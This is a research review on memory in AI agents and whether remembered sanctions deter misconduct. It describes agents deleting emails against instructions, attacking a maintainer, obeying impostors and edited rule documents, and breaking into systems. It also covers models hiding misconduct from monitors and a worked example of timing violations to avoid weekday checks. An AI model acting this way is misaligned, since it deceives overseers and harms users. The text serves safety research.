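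The violation rate rose with the amount of filler in all seven combinations of model and platform. The rise was steepest for Claude Haiku 4.5 and smallest for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 reached 10% on OpenClaw and 30% on SecLaw, or about two and six failures, respectively, in 20 test jobs. No agent pointed out that its own procedure was unsafe.

The researchers suggest that the extra text drew attention away from safety instructions and made access to passwords seem routine. They did not test these explanations separately. If diluted attention is the cause, a note about a past sanction would also have less effect, even if it stayed in the agent's context.

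The risky material can do harm only after the agent retrieves it, so a monitor can look for it before the agent answers. The researchers' monitor compares the people and details in the request with those in the retrieved records. It caught 97.0% of memory-induced violations in the medical practice and 98.4% at the registrar. Its overall scores imply that roughly half of its warnings were false alarms. That may be acceptable if a warning only makes the agent answer without the suspect records, but it would create a lot of work if a person had to review every warning.

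### Misleading memories and biased praise

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts an agent with misleading entries in its memory. The entries are mostly accurate but omit a warning or stretch a conclusion. One example is a string of stories about coffee curing headaches. The agent then answers three related questions, and each answer is added to its memory. In some runs, a simulated user also praises risky shortcuts and complains about cautious advice.

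The benchmark has 108 sets of questions on subjects such as health, finance and privacy. The table averages the published results for nine models and shows how often they gave the unsafe advice.

| Set-up | First question | Third question | Third question, after biased feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 76.2% | 75.2% | 85.5% |
| Added safety instructions | 55.5% | 54.5% | 69.6% |
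| Tools to correct memory and search the web | 38.3% | 35.4% | 49.9% |

Storing the agent's own answers did not make its advice worse on average. The misleading entries had already caused most of their harm by the first question, and the advice got worse after that only with the biased feedback. A user's praise can therefore undo an agent's caution within a few exchanges. An operator who uses sanctions to deter the agent would have to compete with users who approve of the shortcut.

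The correction tool worked better than safety instructions because the agent could rewrite a bad memory entry before answering. Part of the benefit probably came from the web search that accompanied the tool. An operator who relies on records of past sanctions would need to prevent such a tool from changing them.

Xie and colleagues attribute the unsafe behaviour to memory, and their evidence supports this for the advice questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe advice on 67.0% of first questions with memory and 27.3% without it. Two Qwen models also did much better without memory.

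The benchmark also includes 83 sets of tasks in which agents use tools such as email and online shops. On these, however, memory did not appear to make agents less safe. Qwen3-32B acted unsafely in 89.2% of the third tasks both with and without memory. Qwen3-Next-80B did so in 84.3% with memory and 88.0% without it. Their unsafe rates rose from the first task to the third even without memory, so the later tasks were probably just harder. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle both parts of the benchmark better.

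### What decides the direction

What an agent learns from a violation depends largely on the signal that decides what to store. A system that learns from completed tasks can store a violation as a strategy, as in the disk-space case, whereas one that learns from safety feedback would store a warning against it. SafeCoEvo learns from the benchmark's safety verdicts, while the agents in the misevolution study kept whatever had helped them finish a job or earn a good rating.

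The best evidence that this signal matters comes from comparisons within single studies. In MemEvoBench, adding praise for shortcuts raised unsafe advice by about 10 points by the third question, with the same models, starting memories and questions. Shao and colleagues found a similar effect in an agent with no memory of past tasks and no change to its weights. A program redesigned the agent's workflow to score better on coding problems, and the winning design generated three answers and picked the best. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, apparently because the selection step favoured the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could also be the most dangerous.

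Agents can also become less safe without selection for success. The office assistants in Al-Tawaha and colleagues' experiment received no ratings, and their memories held routine correspondence, but they became less safe because the systems retrieved information where it did not belong. Adding verified safety lessons might help such an agent recognise the problem, but it would still be retrieving one patient's notes for another. Limiting which records each request can reach addresses the cause more directly.

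Comparisons between the studies also need care because SafeCoEvo had a guard checking the agent's actions and a trustworthy verdict after every task, while the agents that became less safe had neither. None of these experiments ran the same agent on the same series of tasks while changing only the rule for what to store. Such an experiment would show how much of SafeCoEvo's advantage comes from storing safety feedback rather than from its guard and the quality of its verdicts.

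### Avoidance or deterrence

The safety gains seem to come from the agent remembering what to avoid and from a guard that blocks some of its actions. Blocking an action incapacitates the agent rather than deterring it. The lessons from the power-cut example describe what to do next time, but include no penalty to the agent for having done otherwise. In SafeCoEvo, the acting model never loses anything when it causes harm. Only the guard, a separate model, is penalized, through training that changes it after it misjudges an event.

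SafeCoEvo's rules for writing lessons also remove most of the information that deterrence would need. To keep lessons general, the rules exclude which benchmark is being used and how the evaluator works. An agent that reads these lessons cannot estimate how likely anyone is to check its work, or what would happen if they did. This is arguably safer, because the lessons don't help the agent identify when the risk of being caught is low. LiSA similarly gives the agent behind its filter no reason to expect a sanction, since it improves the filter's judgement about which requests to allow.

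The records of success are closer to incentives because they pair each action with the rating it received. A customer-service agent that grants unjustified refunds may be predicting another good rating, or it may just be copying what worked. An agent that predicts ratings from its records could presumably also predict sanctions from them, whereas a copying agent would respond only to past outcomes.

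The 40 misleading histories could help separate these explanations. An experimenter could add to each history that an audit later suspended the agent's permission to act in that way, and then tell half of the agents that audits have ended. If only the other half refrained, they would be predicting a sanction and not just copying a record. In the original cases, an average of 71.8% of responses were unsafe, which leaves plenty of room for a sanction to reduce the rate.

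## Deployed agents and the risk of learning to avoid detection

Researchers choose the task, the memory and the sanction in a controlled experiment, but in ordinary use owners correct their agents, strangers accuse or deceive them, and the agents often write their own records of what happened. Observing deployed agents rarely reveals why they behaved as they did, but it can show whether a correction reached memory at all and how people exploit a memory they can influence.

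### Agents with memory in a live laboratory

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, provides the most detailed observations. In February 2026 they ran six agents and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. All ran on OpenClaw, which keeps long-term notes in a file called MEMORY.md and writes a separate log for each day. When the context window is nearly full, OpenClaw prompts the agent to save important information, then compresses the conversation into a summary. An agent can rewrite all of these files, as well as its own operating instructions.

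The researchers gave the agents email accounts, a server on the chat platform Discord and unrestricted use of the command line. This went against OpenClaw's security advice not to let untrusted people talk to an agent. The researchers looked for single examples of failure, so the study cannot show how common each kind of failure is.

In one case, a researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. The agents later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, where Doug warned Mira that the researcher was probing their file systems. Mira replied "Lesson learned" and promised to stop complying with such requests. But Shapira and colleagues could not find a lasting entry about the new policy in Mira's memory files, and they did not observe how Mira handled a later request. An owner who read only the chat would have thought the correction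 had worked.

A record of misconduct does not protect an agent in channels where it cannot access that record, as happened with another agent, Ash. A researcher kept asking Ash for information about other users, and Ash refused to deal with that person any further. The researcher then changed their display name to match the owner's. Ash noticed the deception because the account's ID number was still the same. But when the researcher opened a new private channel under the false name, Ash had no access to the earlier conversation and accepted the researcher as its owner. At the researcher's request, it deleted its persistent files, including its memory, and gave the researcher administrative access.

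Ash also deleted records because someone accused it of wrongdoing. It had published a post naming six researchers without their consent, and one of them objected. Ash offered to remove his name, but he rejected the offer and kept demanding more. Ash deleted the researchers' names, email addresses and research descriptions from its memory and agreed to leave the server, but it refused to delete the whole MEMORY.md file. The dispute ended when Ash's owner said it could stay.

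The complaint was legitimate, and removing the names was a reasonable remedy. However, someone who wanted to erase the record of a sanction could apply the same pressure. The deletion was also incomplete, because the names were still in the context of Ash's current session. Ash had said the record was gone, which made its later answers look dishonest.

Records of sanctions can also be false from the start. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and save a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added a list of banned members with alleged offences such as violence. When asked to enforce the bans, Ash removed people from the server, including members of the research team. No one had to file a report, unlike in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, where false reports got agents removed.

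Further edits to the constitution added instructions for Ash to manipulate other agents into shutting down. Ash refused about half of the requests to follow such edits, but always complied after the researcher reworded them. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked.

An agent outside the laboratory kept a list of "arrests" and put Ash on it for deleting a researcher's password without authorisation. The password was fictional, the researcher had asked Ash to delete the email containing it, and the email was still in the mailbox. There is no sign that the listing affected Ash's behaviour, but an agent that trusted the list would have avoided Ash because of a misleading charge.

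### Two personal agents after a reprimand

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her inbox. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to wait for her approval before acting. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails. Screenshots quoted by Futurism show that it continued after she told it to stop. She then ran to her computer and shut down the program.

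The account is based on Yue's own posts and screenshots. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page is worded more cautiously than the press coverage and states that the agent "reportedly tried to delete" her emails.

When Yue reprimanded the agent, it replied that it remembered her instruction and had violated it. It said it had recorded a hard rule in memory to show the plan and get explicit approval before acting. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that the agent wrote this rule in MEMORY.md, which survives when OpenClaw compresses the conversation. Yue had given the original instruction only in the chat.

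Yue thinks the instruction disappeared when her large inbox triggered that compression, which is hard to reconcile with the agent's claim to remember it. The agent may have recovered the instruction from a log, or may just have agreed with a reprimand that repeated it. Its confession is therefore weak evidence that it knew the instruction while it was deleting her emails. If the instruction was no longer in its context, no threat of punishment for breaking it could have deterred the agent.

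The new entry should make the rule less likely to disappear. As reported, though, it includes no penalty, so it gives the agent no reason to expect one. The reports do not describe the agent's later behaviour, so it is unknown whether it followed the new rule.

More is known about what happened after an agent attacked a software maintainer. An account called crabby-rathbun offered a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Willison (2026) reports that the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, closed the request, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice. If the agent wrote the post on its own, the case shows that an agent can respond to a setback by publicly attacking the person responsible, although the setback here was a rejected contribution, not a sanction for breaking a rule.

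The operator later came forward anonymously and, according to The Decoder, denied ordering the post or reading it before publication. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted autonomously, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person pretended to be an agent. An earlier post on The Shamblog shows that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that period. This suggests automation but does not rule out an instruction from the operator.

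The operator says that when the agent reported the negative reaction, they told it only that "you should act more professional". The agent published an apology within the same 59 hours. Shambaugh reports no further attacks, although the agent kept submitting code to other projects and the original post stayed online. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack, and the account later became inactive.

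This is how an agent might behave after a successful correction, but there are other explanations. Many people besides the operator had criticised the agent, and it is unclear whether the operator's remark came before the apology. The observation period was also short. In a later comment, the agent wrote that it had received guidance not to "waste tokens arguing" with maintainers, so some correction may have lasted. But the same comment suggested that the agent had given itself this guidance, and Shambaugh advises against relying on the comment.

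The correction also conflicted with the agent's other instructions. Its personality file, which it could edit, included the line "Don't stand down". The operator did not know when that line had appeared. A reprimand in a chat may have little lasting effect if a file that the agent reads in every session encourages the opposite behaviour.

### Sanctions in the 2026 incident record

Lemieux and Abouzeid looked for the influence of sanctions in a wider set of 18 incidents, most of which happened during training or evaluation and so are not evidence about everyday use. They found no clear anticipation of sanctions, and argue that the nearest analogue is restrictive deterrence, in which offenders act more carefully instead of stopping.

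The record fits the first part of the argument but is a poor test of it. In the largest incident, agents in an OpenAI evaluation used a software repository as a message board and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board took part. The evaluation ran without a monitor on the agents' reasoning, and Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that the consequences fell on developers, partners and victims rather than on the agents. Even an agent that weighed sanctions carefully would therefore have had no reason to hold back.

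Some agents did show restraint. One agent on the message board declined to join because it considered the attack "clearly unethical". An Anthropic research model stopped when it recognised that its target was a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when there were signs that the attack was unauthorised. These agents seem to have responded to information about the rule or the harm, and none is reported to have mentioned a penalty. This supports Lemieux and Abouzeid's reading only weakly, because a model's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its behaviour.

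For the second part of the argument, they cite training experiments in which models were penalised for misconduct that a monitor saw, and learned to hide it instead of stopping. Neither example comes from their 18 incidents, and they acknowledge that nobody has shown that training works by the same mechanism as people's avoidance of sanctions.

A drug dealer who hides his goods expects that the police might arrest him, but a training penalty works without any such expectation. It makes visible misconduct less likely and leaves hidden misconduct unpunished, so the hidden kind can remain after training. The result looks like restrictive deterrence, even though the model may never have considered the risk of a sanction.

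Two other findings in the paper may come closer to showing a response to being watched. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a person challenged an agent that was using false identities to get malicious code accepted. The agent altered its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. This happened within a single run, so it did not require a training penalty. But exposure would also have stopped the agent from finishing its task, and the institute concluded that it acted to complete that task.

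In follow-up experiments, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that an outside observer would not see its answers. The model seems to have been less candid when observed, perhaps because it was guarding against some consequence or because training had taught it to reassure outsiders. Lemieux and Abouzeid treat this as partial evidence that agents respond to perceived risk, but consider its direction ambiguous.

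While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, some instances wrote summaries to replace their earlier context and included instructions to hide mistakes. The instances that read those summaries often followed the instructions. A monitor that covered 20% of samples caught the problem six weeks later.

OpenAI hypothesizes that deceptive answers had earned higher rewards. If so, the agents concealed mistakes because doing so was rewarded, and no sanction was involved. The case shows that stored text can carry concealment into a later context, but not that a remembered punishment causes concealment.

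### When a record of escapes becomes a guide

Memory could make restrictive deterrence worse by recording which violations went unpunished. None of the deployed cases shows an agent using its records this way, but the deterrence condition implies that a calculating agent would.

Suppose the coding agent's user checks the logs only on weekdays. The agent's records contain 20 weekday deletions, 8 of them sanctioned, and 20 weekend deletions that nobody noticed. As in the earlier example, the agent starts as if it had seen one sanction in ten violations, gains 10 from a deletion, loses 100 from a sanction, and does not discount the future.

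| Records the agent uses | Estimated risk | Expected cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 deletions | 9/50 | 18.0 | Refrains |
| Weekday deletions, on a weekday | 9/30 | 30.0 | Refrains |
| Weekend deletions, at a weekend | 1/30 | 3.3 | Deletes |

An agent that knows only how often deletions are punished overall doesn't delete the originals on any day, while one that tracks punishment by day moves its deletions to the weekend. The user, who looks only at weekday logs, sees no more deletions and concludes that the sanctions worked. Each further weekend deletion also goes unpunished, which lowers the agent's estimate of the risk again.

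A retrieval system that fetches entries resembling the current situation could do this sorting without the agent intending it, provided the entries mentioned the day. On a Saturday, the agent would then read mostly about deletions that nobody punished. If copies of the agent shared the store, what one copy discovered would be available to all of them.

Some evidence supports parts of this account. In Zhang and colleagues' work, models hid information where a checking rule let them escape a penalty. In Shao and colleagues' work, agents repeated actions that their records described as successful. It is still conjecture that an agent would combine these abilities over weeks of ordinary work.

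Training can also make unpunished violations more common, even without a written record. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that probing for vulnerabilities increased and was reinforced during one training run. Transluce, an independent research organisation, found similar probing by agents as early as March 2026. It judged the evidence consistent with learning across training runs, but not proof of it.

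### Aims that spread through shared memory

Besides passing on estimates of risk, a shared store might spread an aim that few instances of a model hold at first. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* gives an example in which an AI occasionally objects to how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does little about this, but sometimes it leaves a note urging later instances to improve that treatment. Some of the instances that read the note adopt the aim and write notes of their own, and the aim grows into a reason to take power from the developer.

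The argument depends on selection. An instance with long-term aims has a reason to influence its successors, while one concerned only with its current task does not, so long-term aims are more likely than others to end up in the store. As a simplified model, suppose a note reaches n later instances, and each has a probability q of adopting the aim and writing an equally persuasive note. Each note then leads to nq new ones on average, and the aim spreads while nq is greater than 1. If 1,000 instances read each note and one in 500 passes the aim on, nq is 2, which is enough for the aim to spread.

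Testing before release might miss such aims, because they would be rare or absent then. Redwood Research adds that a developer could build a large artificial memory for testing, but could not easily reproduce the long chain of events that shapes a real one. These aims would also give an agent a stake in later episodes, and so a reason to hide violations.

The post calls the risk speculative and cites no clear example. It also leaves open how such aims would spread. Notes, shared documents and continuing training are all possible channels, but training on human feedback offers no obvious one, because people decide which behaviour to reinforce.

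Some of the 2026 cases show conduct spreading through shared text. In an experiment at Anthropic, one Claude agent recorded that it was uncomfortable inventing new ways for models to misbehave, and declined to do so. Later agents that shared its notebook also declined. The usual metrics looked normal, and people noticed only after three days. In the Hugging Face incident, an agent that had been hesitating went ahead after another posted on the message board that authorisation had arrived.

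In these cases, a refusal of one task and a claim of permission spread, but neither is a long-term aim. Lemieux and Abouzeid also caution that copies of one model may respond alike to the same situation without influencing each other. To tell whether the agents influenced each other, researchers would need to know which agents read which messages, and to compare them with agents that had no shared channel.

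### Safer ways to remember sanctions

Some of these failures can be prevented fairly simply by having software or an authorised person write the record of a sanction and letting the agent only read it, much as DeChant proposes for memories in general. Mira then could not have announced a lesson without a record, and a stranger's editable document could not have served as a list of bans.

A verified record must also identify people reliably. Shapira and colleagues suggest storing the owner's permanent Discord ID in the agent's instructions, which would have exposed the impostor in the new channel. They note that this is much harder when an agent works across several platforms, which may not share a stable form of identification.

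Explaining a sanction helps an agent connect it to the right act, as Cahyono's audit messages did for GPT-6-Luna. The explanation should name the rule and the penalty but need not reveal how anyone discovered the act. For training, Lemieux and Abouzeid recommend keeping monitoring separate from the reward so that the model does not learn to satisfy the monitor. They also warn against penalising every departure from instructions, since that would discourage justified refusals as well as misconduct.

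Limiting agents' memory would slow the spread of aims. Redwood Research proposes deleting long-term memory periodically, keeping several separate stores, and running some instances without memory. In the calculation above, separate stores reduce n, the number of instances that read each note. Redwood also suggests keeping memory in readable text and monitoring the agent's actions with a copy of the model that has no access to the store. Readable text may make the agent less capable, and can still contain hidden messages. A monitor without the agent's memory may miss a harmful action that looks harmless out of context.

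Agents will recreate what an operator deletes if whatever caused them to create it remains. OpenAI erased its agents' message board when it rebuilt its repository after an outage in July, and the agents set the board up again four days later. Deletion can also remove useful sanctions. An operator could avoid this by letting ordinary notes expire but keeping verified sanctions until someone reviews them.

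Keeping detection details out of memory is harder to reconcile with deterrence. Under SafeCoEvo's rules, lessons leave out how the evaluator works, but a sanction can deter an agent only if the agent has some idea of the risk. In the weekday example, the operator could store the overall rate of 20% (8 sanctions in 40 deletions) and leave out the days. That figure is enough to deter deletions throughout the week, as long as the agent cannot work out the pattern from its old transcripts. Checking the logs just as often but on randomly chosen days would be safer, because it would remove the pattern.
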